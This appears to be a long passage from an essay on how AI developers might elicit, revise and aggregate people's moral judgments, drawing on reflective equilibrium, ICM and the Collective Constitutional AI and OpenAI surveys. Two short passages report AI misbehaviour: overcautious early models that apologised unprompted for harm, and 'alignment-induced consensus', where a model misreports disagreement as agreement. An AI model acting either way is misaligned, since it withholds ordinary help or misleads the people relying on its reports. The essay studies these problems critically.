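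Even if the effect lasted, it may not have been a change of moral view, since a student could eat less meat to avoid heart disease without concluding that eating it is wrong. The talk explained that beef causes more greenhouse gas emissions than poultry or fish, so students persuaded by the climate argument had reason to cut beef first. But they cut beef by about 11 percent and poultry and fish by about 9 percent, and the fall in beef was not statistically significant. Students seem to have followed the general advice to eat less meat more than the climate argument.

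### When opinions change but eating doesn't

Researchers have also tried to change views about meat by appealing to coherence. Someone who eats pigs but would never eat a dog may find it hard to say why. Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021), in *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, tested "memes" that highlight the moral similarities between pigs and dogs. Earlier coherence-based interventions had changed beliefs about abstract principles, as in the 2015 experiments on a utilitarian principle. The researchers asked whether such interventions could also change an everyday belief that affects routine behavior.

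The memes come closer to a confrontation than the lesson at Riverside does, because they rely on two judgments the viewer already holds. But the similarity between dogs and pigs doesn't determine which judgment should change. The viewer could think worse of eating pigs, think better of eating dogs, or keep both judgments on the grounds that dogs are companions and pigs aren't.

People may also change their beliefs or intentions without changing their behavior. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute documentary in three randomized experiments. Even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate. The researchers recommend hiding the purpose of such studies from participants, who may otherwise report the intentions they think the researchers want.

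*Interventions and Animal Consumption* reports a similar result from college classes. Lessons on animal ethics generally weakened students' justifications for eating animals, but had no measurable effect on how much meat they said they ate. *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, a 2018 systematic review, covers two trials that appealed to people's existing values. They matched messages to the consequence of eating meat that each participant cared about most, or to traits such as being compassionate or logical. The trials found no evidence that these messages reduced even the amount of meat people intended to eat.

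A meta-analysis by Green, Smith and Mathur, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), estimates the average effect of interventions on consumption at 0.07 standard deviations. The effect in the first Riverside study is closer to this average than its odds ratios may suggest. Dividing the logarithm of those ratios by 1.81, a common conversion, gives about 0.09 standard deviations for all purchases and 0.14 for the larger ones.

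Studies can easily miss effects this small. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also gave students a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and 10 percent of those who used it bought a vegetarian meal, whichever lesson they had attended. One meal from each of 373 students is too little data to tell whether the result from the receipts failed to replicate. An effect with the same odds ratio as the one on larger purchases would have raised the figure only from 10 to about 12.5 percent, and the margin of error was about 6 points in either direction.

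### Courses, deliberation and conversations with AI

More extensive instruction changes opinions on many topics at once. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) surveyed 137 students at the start and end of a moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students who weren't taking it. On 12 controversies, including abortion, immigration and reparations for slavery, the philosophy students changed their ratings by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale more than the others. They were also more likely to switch sides.

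The comparison group accounts for changes in ratings that would have happened anyway. But the students had chosen the course, so they may have been more willing to reconsider.

The students also reported how much they relied on intuition and on deliberation for each judgment. Those who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more than others. Confidence after reflection is therefore a poor sign that someone has reconsidered, since people can also use reflection to find better reasons for what they already thought. Oktar and colleagues did not test whether the new views lasted after the course.

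The best-known long-term follow-up of an organized deliberation is of "America in One Room", which brought more than 500 registered US voters together in 2019 to discuss five political issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2024) compared participants with a control group about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The paper attributes these differences to greater political engagement. If so, the event changed behavior partly by getting participants to pay more attention to politics afterwards, and their later votes don't show that the opinions they formed that weekend lasted.

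Conversations with AI systems can also have lasting effects, at least on factual and political beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory people endorsed reduced their belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and that this effect had not shrunk two months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on political attitudes faded more, with roughly 40 percent of the immediate effect remaining after a month. Political effects may fade more because someone who changes her mind about a policy is more likely to hear the other side again, while someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may have learned a fact that is still true two months later.

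A developer can't learn from either result how long someone will keep a principle that a chatbot helped her revise. But both show that persistence is a weak test of whether a view is really hers, because the effects of skillful persuasion can also last.

### Which outcome does a developer need?

Training data record what a respondent says at one moment, so the developer needs evidence that she will still hold that view later. If she adds the exception for people at risk to "never withhold relevant information" but drops it within a month, the developer will train a model on a view she held only briefly.

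Related judgments matter at least as much, because a model generalizes from the answers it learns. The researcher can check them with a new case, such as one about the ex-partner's work schedule. She should save that case for the later session, since the respondent could repeat her answer about the address from memory.

Whether a person acts on her view usually matters less. She can sincerely think an assistant should protect strangers' privacy and still gossip about her neighbors, and she may want the assistant to behave better than she does. If a student thinks factory farming is wrong but buys a chicken sandwich, it would be a mistake to discard her view for that reason.

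A person's behavior matters when an AI system acts on her behalf. If an assistant orders her lunch, her stated view favors a vegetarian meal, but she may have a history of buying chicken. Her purchases don't establish which meal she would endorse, since she may regard the chicken as a lapse. But they show that the developer can't use her moral opinion alone to predict what she will accept, so the assistant should ask her.

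### How long to wait before asking again

Waiting a week is too short to show that a change has lasted. If 40 percent of an effect remains after 30 days and it fades at a constant rate, the share left after seven days is

0.40^(7/30) ≈ 0.81.

A researcher who repeated the question after a week would find four fifths of the original effect and might conclude that it was permanent. In practice, effects often fade faster at first, but the influence of the false answers in the Swedish experiments lasted more than a week.

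Four weeks is a reasonable minimum to wait before asking people again. Most of a temporary effect like the one above would be gone by then. The interval is also practical, since McLellan's final session came about four weeks after the treatment, and Benjamin and colleagues brought students back after two to four weeks. The evidence doesn't show that four weeks is a threshold, and a view that lasts that long may not last a year. For a model that will stay in use longer, the developer should ask a random subset again after six months or a year.

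The retest also needs a comparison with unrevised answers. Suppose 100 respondents switched from giving out the address to withholding it after a confrontation, and 70 still want to withhold it four weeks later. If 86 of 100 similar respondents who were not confronted give the same answer as before, the revised answers are less stable by 16 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size. If only 72 do, the revised answers are about as stable as unrevised ones, and the instability comes from the difficulty of the question.

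The researcher should not repeat the argument before the retest. If the respondent has gone back to her original view, she may have forgotten a good reason or thought of a better one. The researcher should therefore show her both answers and ask which she now stands by. If she can't decide, the researcher should record that.

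## Is a more coherent set of values a better one?

A revised view can last for years and still be wrong. Once the respondent has added her exception for people at risk, her principle and her verdicts agree. The usual argument that this makes her views better has three steps:

- A person's considered judgments have some credibility before she starts to reflect.
- Adjusting judgments and principles to each other removes more errors than it introduces.
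- So she ends up with views that are better justified than the ones she started with.

The conclusion is modest. It compares the respondent with her earlier self, and doesn't claim that her new views are true.

### Do considered judgments start out credible?

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think a more coherent set of values is a better one. Being sure of a moral judgment doesn't make it credible, and a set of such judgments could fit together without being true, as the events in a novel do. We trust memory partly because we can check it against photographs and other people's accounts, but we have no separate record of moral facts.

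*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defense of the method, argues that we have little choice but to justify moral principles by appealing to human judgment of some kind, because nobody can derive them from morally neutral facts. That is a good reason to start from people's judgments, but it doesn't show that those judgments are right more often than wrong, as the next step of the argument requires.

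### When does adjustment remove errors?

Suppose five cases all have the same right answer, and the respondent judges each one correctly with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. She then changes the minority verdicts to match the majority. The probability that the majority is right is

0.7⁵ + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² ≈ 0.84,

so reflection raises her expected accuracy from 70 to 84 percent. But if she judges each case correctly with a probability of only 0.4, the same procedure lowers her accuracy to 32 percent. It also achieves nothing if a single prejudice determines all five verdicts, because they agree already.

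A respondent might think husbands are entitled to know where their wives are, even after a divorce. He might say that the assistant should give a man his ex-wife's address, tell him when she leaves work and let him read her messages. His principle explains all three judgments. If he has a slight doubt about the messages, that doubt conflicts with his other views, and suppressing it would make his views more coherent but worse.

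Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give an extreme case of this problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Someone might hold, as a considered judgment, that killing at random is morally required. He can follow the method, keep that judgment and reach an equilibrium, but this hardly justifies his view. One remedy would be to admit only judgments that are already justified, but then someone would have to decide which ones those are before reflection begins, and the method was supposed to settle that. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can secure reasonable commitments without a strong filter on the initial judgments, and that it is more plausible if it drops even Rawls's mild filter.

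The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism. The scientist's findings are unreasonable even if he seems to follow scientific procedure, and we don't blame the procedure. T. M. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone reached an equilibrium conscientiously and still deny that he is justified. These replies avoid the absurd conclusion that the killer's values are justified, but they also mean that reaching equilibrium isn't enough, so they don't help a developer who trusts a set of values because it is coherent.

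Less extreme starting points also lead people to different equilibria. Scanlon advises finding where two people's reflections diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. Two people can accept that result, but a developer still has to choose what the assistant tells the caller.

### Bad rules that survive reflection

For Goodman, a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences people accept. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) use psychological evidence to argue that some plainly invalid rules would pass this test. The standard example is the gambler's fallacy. A gambler may expect heads after every run of tails, endorse that rule when someone states it, and find nothing to revise, even though the chance of heads on a fair coin is still one half. In *Reflective Equilibrium,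 Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) goes further and argues that reflective equilibrium can't determine which of several ways of reasoning we should choose.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can answer that the gambler has not reflected enough. She should also consider probability theory and records of real coin tosses, which contradict her rule. The man who believes in husbands' entitlements should consider rival principles and the fact that some men use an ex-wife's address to stalk or attack her. Wide reflection can also include arguments against relying on moral judgments. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge because they evolved to react to that kind of violence, and that this has no moral significance. Someone who finds this convincing can revise their judgment that pushing him is wrong.

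Background theories help only if they have support of their own, so Daniels adds an independence constraint. Suppose the man defends his principle with a theory that women can't judge their own safety. If he believes the theory only because he already thinks husbands should get the addresses, it gives his principle no further support.

Even in the wide version, arguments affect the outcome only if the person accepts them. The gambler who hears about probability and remains unconvinced is still in equilibrium. Her predictions about the coins will at least keep failing, whereas the man may never meet such plain evidence against his principle. Singer also calls the method "close to vacuous", because its defenders revise it to accommodate every criticism and then argue about ethics as before. Scanlon accepts much of this, but answers that people using the method still can't exempt any class of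 judgments from scrutiny in advance.

Because a short survey reaches a narrow equilibrium at best, the objections to the narrow version apply to it in full.

### Consistency by deletion

The woman in the address case has one conflict, between "never withhold relevant information" and her refusal to help the caller. She can respond in several ways, and the last column shows what her principles then imply about a new request, for the ex-partner's work schedule:

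| What she does | Conflicts left | Implication for the work schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as it is | 1 | Disclose it |
| Adds the exception for people at risk | 0 | Withhold it |
| Deletes the principle | 0 | None |

Adding an exception to a principle gets the same coherence score as deleting the principle. Anyone can become perfectly consistent by deleting every general claim they hold, however many there are, because verdicts on different cases can't contradict each other unless some general claim connects them.

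In the income experiment, people resolved most conflicts between their principles and their case judgments by dropping the principle. Confronting people with these conflicts was a success if measured by how many were resolved, but it left the researchers with fewer principles to apply to new cases.

Deleting principles can be a considered choice rather than an evasion. Some philosophers think that ethics is too local and practical for general principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether they could also reach reflective equilibrium. It notes that the index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgments "at all levels of generality", which doesn't require principles. But a consistency score can't distinguish someone who deletes their principles after long thought from someone who does so to finish the survey. The formal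 model does penalize an empty theory, by an amount that depends on the model's weights.

### Coherence without people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm that labels data by looking for coherence, without any human labels. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Given a list of claims, it searches for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score

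U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), where P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims).

P(D) is mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, the model estimates how probable the label yᵢ is, given all the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D) and usually starts at 50.

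Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The probabilities here are invented:

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
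| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

Logic alone can't determine whether to condemn both lying and cheating or approve of both. Condemning both scores higher on mutual predictability, but calling everything true, the algorithm's counterpart to deleting every principle, scores higher still. With α at 50, it gains about 11 points in predictability and loses only 4 for contradictions (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice). ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules in a test on pairs of chatbot responses, the algorithm almost always gave every item the same label.

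The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck. On a test about common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong. But in preliminary tests, the search often got stuck in a poor solution when every item started with a label, whether random or the model's own first guess. People also start reflecting with views on most things, so they may get stuck more easily than an algorithm that starts with eight labels.

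Mutual predictability can also give a high score to a set of labels that the model rates as unlikely. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this score as an easier-to-compute substitute for the probability of the whole set. Suppose the model assigns a 90 percent probability to a community condemning every act on a list, and 10 percent to it approving of them all. If all the other labels are "approve", the model predicts with certainty that the last one is too. Complete approval then gets a perfect score, the same as complete condemnation, although the model rates condemnation as nine times as likely.

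### ICM on moral questions

In January 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on moral data with four open-weight models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. For every model, ICM's labels matched the human labels on at least 81 percent of 2,024 items sampled from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgments such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

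ETHICS, another benchmark, divides moral questions by type. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ICM raised accuracy from 65 to 86 percent on commonsense morality and from about 58 to 80 percent on duties and justice. On utilitarian questions, where the model picks the more pleasant of two experiences, accuracy rose only from 52 to 60 percent. For most tasks, training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on human labels.

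The researchers also combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people and checked whether the models affirmed the rights of every group. Pretrained models failed in 12 percent of cases, chatbots in 10 percent and ICM in 4 percent. But the expected answer to each statement is the same for every group, and the pretrained models already gave it about 88 percent of the time, so an algorithm that changes outlying answers to match the majority should do well here. The test also counts some defensible answers as failures. A model that denies that people from North Korea "have the right" to leave their country may be describing their situation correctly. All the models did better when the wording was "should have" instead.

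### What agreement with human labels shows

These results show that a pretrained model can reproduce common moral opinions without labeled examples. They don't show that coherence leads to moral truth, because the model learned from human writing and the test labels also record human opinions. Norm Bank is meant to describe what people think, not to set a standard of what is right. ICM might do just as well with a model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society and tested against the slaveholders' judgments.

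Coherence can sometimes recover facts. When Wen and colleagues had ICM guess which of two blog posts a man had written, it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human annotators. They could check the guesses because the bloggers had stated their gender. On helpfulness and harmlessness, ICM also beat training on human labels (68.0 to 65.5 percent), but the correct answer there was the majority view of four annotators. ICM therefore predicted a consensus better than training on noisy labels from one annotator per item did.

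The moral benchmarks also leave out many hard cases. ETHICS discarded ambiguous items and kept those on which, for example, four of five annotators agreed. Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS, so doing well on both is weaker confirmation than doing well on two unrelated tests.

ICM fails when a value is unusual. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, told the model only to judge which poem was better, and found that ICM did no better than guessing. ICM would have the same problem with a respondent's rare moral conviction, and could return a perfectly coherent set of labels that reflects other people's values instead.

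*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions why language models should be logically coherent. People aim to represent one coherent world, but a model's training text generally contradicts itself. ICM may find one coherent set of views in that text, but its score doesn't show that those are the views to follow. Wen and colleagues themselves say that humans would still have to write a constitution and check whether the model interprets it as intended.

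### Checks from outside

A procedure needs tests that respondents can't pass just by making their answers consistent. One test is whether a respondent's revised principle predicts her judgments of new cases, such as the work schedule. She can't pass it by deleting her principles, because an empty set predicts nothing. The researcher should also compare the principle's accuracy with that of a crude rule. If the respondent would disclose in 18 of 20 cases, "always disclose" is right 90 percent of the time.

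Another check is stability on retest, with unrevised answers for comparison.

The man who believes in husbands' entitlements could pass both tests, since his principle predicts his verdicts and he may hold it all his life. To expose its flaws, the researcher has to ask the people it affects, such as women whose ex-husbands have tried to find them. Their answers wouldn't settle whether a principle is right, because people can get used to unfair rules, and some will reject a fair rule that disadvantages them. Their objections are more useful than a count of who accepts the principle, because the researcher can take each one back to the respondent as a new case or argument. This gives the respondent some of the wide reflection that the survey left out.

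## Who gets to revise, and whose judgments count?

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members do. Suppose three people are setting rules for an assistant. They agree that it should give a caller his ex-partner's address if and only if assistants should share all relevant information and the address is relevant.

| | Share all relevant information? | Is the address relevant? | Give it to him? |
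|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

All three people are consistent, so confronting them one at a time would change nothing. But by majority vote, the group accepts the principle, agrees that it covers the address, and refuses to give the address out. If the assistant is to follow consistent rules, someone has to overrule the majority on at least one of these questions.

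In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma. In one example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise has the support of two of the three, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If they voted on the premises and followed the result, they would adopt a plan that none of them wants.

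Other voting rules have the same problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all three of these conditions and still guarantee complete and consistent group judgments that include everything that follows from them:

- It accepts every possible combination of individually rational views.
- It gives everyone's judgments the same weight.
- It decides every proposition by the same rule, using only people's judgments on that proposition.

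Groups therefore have to relax some requirement. They can vote only on the principle and what it covers, then derive the verdict from those votes. Ana, Ben and Carla would then hand over the address. If they instead gave priority to the verdict, they would refuse, and would have to give up either the principle or their claim about what it covers. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which propositions should come first, so people who trust principles and people who trust case judgments may also disagree about the voting procedure.

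A group can also require a larger majority. With k propositions, the judgments it accepts can't conflict if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. For three propositions, this means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's judgments are consistent, so the group's accepted judgments are too. But no answer in the table has more than two thirds of the votes, so this group would have no rule for the caller.

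Majority voting does work if people can be lined up from left to right so that each proposition's supporters are on one side and its opponents on the other. An odd-numbered group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. Discussion might produce such a pattern, and confrontation slightly narrowed disagreement about redistribution in the income experiment. But a developer can't rely on either, and the remaining practical option is to let someone decide for the group.

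### Revising before or after combining the answers

The timing of revision matters even if everyone follows the same rule. Suppose three other people all accept the principle, agree that it covers the address, and still refuse to give the address out. Each person rates their confidence in the principle and in the refusal from 0 to 10, and the rule is to give up whichever they rated lower.

| | Principle | Refusal | Gives up |
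|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 5 | 6 | Principle |
| Eva | 5 | 6 | Principle |
| Finn | 10 | 1 | Refusal |
| Average | 6.7 | 4.3 | Refusal |

If each person revises before the group votes, the assistant refuses by two votes to one. If a researcher averages the ratings before applying the rule, the assistant gives out the address. Only the average reflects how strongly Finn feels. A developer who pools everyone's answers before looking for contradictions has chosen one of these methods, perhaps without realizing that the other could reverse the result.

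### Respondents, the public and experts

If respondents revise their own commitments, they can at least explain which one they gave up and why. A developer could then let each user set the rules for their own assistant instead of combining the respondents' views.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) rejects this solution for driverless cars. In a survey it discusses, 76 percent of people wanted cars to save the most lives in a crash, but people were more willing to buy a car that would protect its own passengers. If everyone chose their own settings, the result could be one that nobody would have voted for. The problem is worse in the address case, because the caller would choose the settings and his ex-partner would bear the risk.

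Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, argues that ordinary people should supply the case judgments, while a philosopher supplies the principles and does the revising. Her main reason is to avoid circularity, as Rawls wanted to. Philosophers know what their theories imply and may have a professional stake in them, so their verdicts are a less independent test of those theories. Baderin compares the public to independent coders who classify observations in an experiment without knowing what result the scientists want. The same argument applies to a company, since an employee who wrote the principle "never withhold relevant information" is badly placed to judge the caller's request impartially.

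Baderin is more doubtful about asking the public for principles. Many people don't have any on the questions that philosophers debate, and those they have may not match their verdicts. In a study she cites, people denied that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but tended to say that particular talented people did deserve more. The political philosopher David Miller would instead have the public supply the principles, and the philosopher could set aside the public's verdicts as more superficial.

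Baderin also thinks that asking the public to reconcile principles with cases largely means asking them to become philosophers. This seems too strong for simple conflicts. Participants in the income experiment managed to drop a principle or change a choice when they saw both on a screen, although they had no chance to write a better principle. Her argument is about accuracy, and she explicitly sets aside the use of reflective equilibrium as a democratic tool. Her reasons for collecting the public's verdicts are good, but they don't show that whoever revises those verdicts has the right to impose the result.

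Savulescu and colleagues want experts to revise on the public's behalf. Their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium, has three steps:

1. Researchers collect public preferences and screen out those that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample.
2. Policymakers and other experts, ideally after a citizens' jury or assembly has met, compare the remaining preferences with the leading ethical theories and accepted guidelines.
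3. They give the most weight to preferences that are both widespread and supported by several theories. They dismiss preferences that most reasonable theories reject, however popular these are.

Savulescu and colleagues test public preferences against ethical theories, using the Moral Machine, an online study that collected about 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should spare. People generally preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, and women rather than men. Utilitarianism supports saving more lives, and so does contractualism, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Savulescu and colleagues agree with the public and the first two theories that the car should save more lives. They reject the preference for women because none of the theories supports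 it. They would presumably also reject a popular belief that men are entitled to their ex-wives' addresses.

This protects people from majority prejudice, but the result depends heavily on who chooses the theories. With a second egalitarian theory on the list, only two of the four theories would have supported saving more lives. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for handling popular preferences that some theories support and others reject. Unlike in ordinary reflective equilibrium, revision also goes mostly one way. Theories can overrule a public preference, but a preference can only change how much weight a theory gets, not its content.

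A direct vote is the obvious democratic alternative, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often produce coarse results that miss people's reasons. A vote on whether assistants should protect privacy, for example, wouldn't show whether voters had the ex-partner's safety in mind. Experts may soon have more chances to try collective reflective equilibrium, since a research program in Singapore named after it includes AI among its topics, according to a job notice Bauer (2026) posted.

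AI companies have so far kept the final decision. They have some claim to it, because they know what their models can do, see misuse that survey participants don't, and have to answer for the product. But they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Two projects show how much influence the public had when a company asked for people's views and then did the revising itself.

### Collective Constitutional AI

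*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers chose the sample to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They added this filter because participants in pilot tests without it submitted confused statements. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

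Participants voted on short statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, the researchers divided participants into two opinion groups based on their voting patterns. They then multiplied each statement's estimated probability of agreement in one group by its probability in the other:

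GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) · P(agree | group B, s).

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. In the raw data, the groups had 708 and 386 members. If everyone in the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one accept a statement, it has 86 percent support overall but a GAC score of only 0.60. If 86 percent of each group accept a second statement, its score is 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. The score therefore gives the smaller group some protection against being outvoted.

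The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. This was sensible technically, because they knew that training worked with a constitution of that size. But it meant that the length of the company's document determined how much agreement a public rule needed to be included.

Researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses. The resulting public constitution had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the project, estimates that about half of the concepts and values in the public constitution overlapped with those in the company's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

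Nobody asked participants to apply their principles to cases or check whether the principles were consistent. With 75 propositions, List and Pettit's guarantee against contradiction would require nearly 99 percent support for each, far more than the cut-off did. One principle favors balanced information that reflects all sides, and another favors responses that don't expand on conspiracy theories. These can conflict when a user asks about a conspiracy theory, and participants never said which should take priority. The researchers left out statements that divided the two groups, such as those on whether the common good should come before individual rights, but the model will still encounter questions on which those values conflict.

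Anthropic trained two small models by the same method, one on the public constitution and one on its own, and compared them:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Language and math | No significant difference |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by people | No significant difference |
| Social stereotypes | Less bias in the public model on all nine dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance |
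| Political opinions | Both models closer to those of liberals than conservatives |

Anthropic calls the difference in bias "clear but small". On contentious topics, the public model also tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. These results are reassuring to anyone who fears that public input makes a model worse. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution, so we can't tell to what extent participants got what they asked for. They also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which may have had little to do with the public's principles.

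Some decisions that participants never saw also had large effects. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses, because the training gave too much weight to harmlessness. The researchers fixed this by adjusting that weight and left the constitution unchanged.

### OpenAI's public survey

In its 2025 survey, which supplied CoVal's prompts, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people for case judgments instead of principles. They ranked responses and explained their choices, and they did not have to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

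The 80 percent average doesn't show how disagreement was distributed among participants. It would be the same if everyone disagreed with the Model Spec a fifth of the time or if a fifth of participants always disagreed with it and everyone else never did. In the second case, the company would have a dissatisfied minority. The reasoning model had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that data rather than the Model Spec's text.

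Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals. Some clarified the text where it was already meant to say what participants wanted, and others would have changed its principles.

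OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt through an internal review. Some led to clarifications or updates, while the company deferred some and rejected others on principle or as impractical. Proposals that affected high-authority rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI also said that more consequential changes needed further deliberation and expert advice, because the survey had asked people about individual responses. Someone who approves of one political message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending tailored versions to millions of voters. Participants could likewise judge erotica without thinking about children's safety.

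These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as votes. But OpenAI could have put the same considerations to participants and asked them again. It also didn't show them the final proposals, which it acknowledges may not match what they meant. This division of labor was close to Baderin's, except that the company took the philosopher's role.

### AI models as revisers

OpenAI also tested whether a model could draft the revisions. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The system kept the proposals that brought rankings based on the Model Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other version, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

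The automated version can handle far more answers, but it missed some things the researcher noticed, such as participants' apparent concern in one conversation about indirect signs of suicidal intent. An automated revision can also score well because it suits how one particular model interprets the text. OpenAI notes that the results may change with a different model.

*Justice After Identity* proposes a larger advisory role for AI, as part of what it calls a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium. An ordinary chatbot has no income or family to protect, unlike a taxpayer judging a tax, and it has learned from the writings of people in many positions. So it might come closer to impartiality than a person who tries to forget their own circumstances.

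Some groups write much more of the training text than others, and developers add their own preferences. The paper suggests describing the same conflict with familiar groups and then with invented ones. If the model decides differently when the groups are familiar, it is responding to its associations with them and not just to the facts. A researcher could similarly swap the sexes of the caller and his ex-partner.

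It also warns of "alignment-induced consensus". Training can reward a model for sounding balanced and inclusive, so the model may offer a moderate compromise even when people hold incompatible views. Suppose half the respondents want the assistant to refuse and end the conversation, while the other half want it to offer to pass on a message. A model might report broad agreement that the assistant should "handle the request with care". Both sides could endorse that sentence, but it doesn't specify what the assistant should do. A researcher could catch this false agreement by asking people from each side what the assistant should do under the proposed rule and comparing their answers.

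According to *Justice After Identity*, people affected by a decision must be able to correct the model's account of their views and challenge how much weight it gives those views. Asking a model to play the ex-partner can help a developer anticipate her objections, but it doesn't replace asking people who have been in her position. I think the recommendation to limit models to advice is right, especially if the company revising its rules also trained the model.

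### Fairness, outcomes and the people who disagree

Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair processes for choosing an AI system's values, not to identify the true moral theory. People may accept rules they dislike if they had a fair say in making them. But a fair process can still produce a bad rule, and a company may produce a better one by ignoring the public.

In Collective Constitutional AI, the model trained on the public's rules did at least as well as the company's model on most of the tests. If it had been more biased, Anthropic would have had to decide whether its own standards outweighed the participants' votes. A company that accepts public rules only if the resulting model passes its tests still has the final say. That may be reasonable, but the company should announce the tests before people vote.

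Giving everyone an equal vote can also be unfair to the people a rule affects most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants have been stalked by an ex-partner. If they all oppose a rule that everyone else accepts, the rule has 98 percent support. Group-aware consensus would protect them only if their votes on other statements also set them apart as a group. This is another reason for a developer to consult such people separately.

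List and Pettit suggest that a group could give someone the power to settle its contradictions, but let dissenting members appeal to an independent judiciary if enough of them think that person has used the power badly. Neither company describes a right of appeal in its account of the project. Both published participants' data, so outsiders can check the analysis and propose a different revision, though the companies don't have to respond.

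A company could offer more than this at little cost. It could send participants the revised rule, the verdicts it overrules and the reasons for overruling them, and ask whether they accept the rule. If a set share of participants objected, or a smaller share of those the rule puts at risk, people outside the team that wrote the rule would have to review it. The company should publish the reviewers' decision and the objections.

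Dissenters who only dislike how an assistant talks to them can change its settings or switch to another assistant. The ex-partner can do neither, because the caller chooses the assistant. She needs a way to complain to its developer without being a customer, and someone at the developer must have the authority to change the rule.
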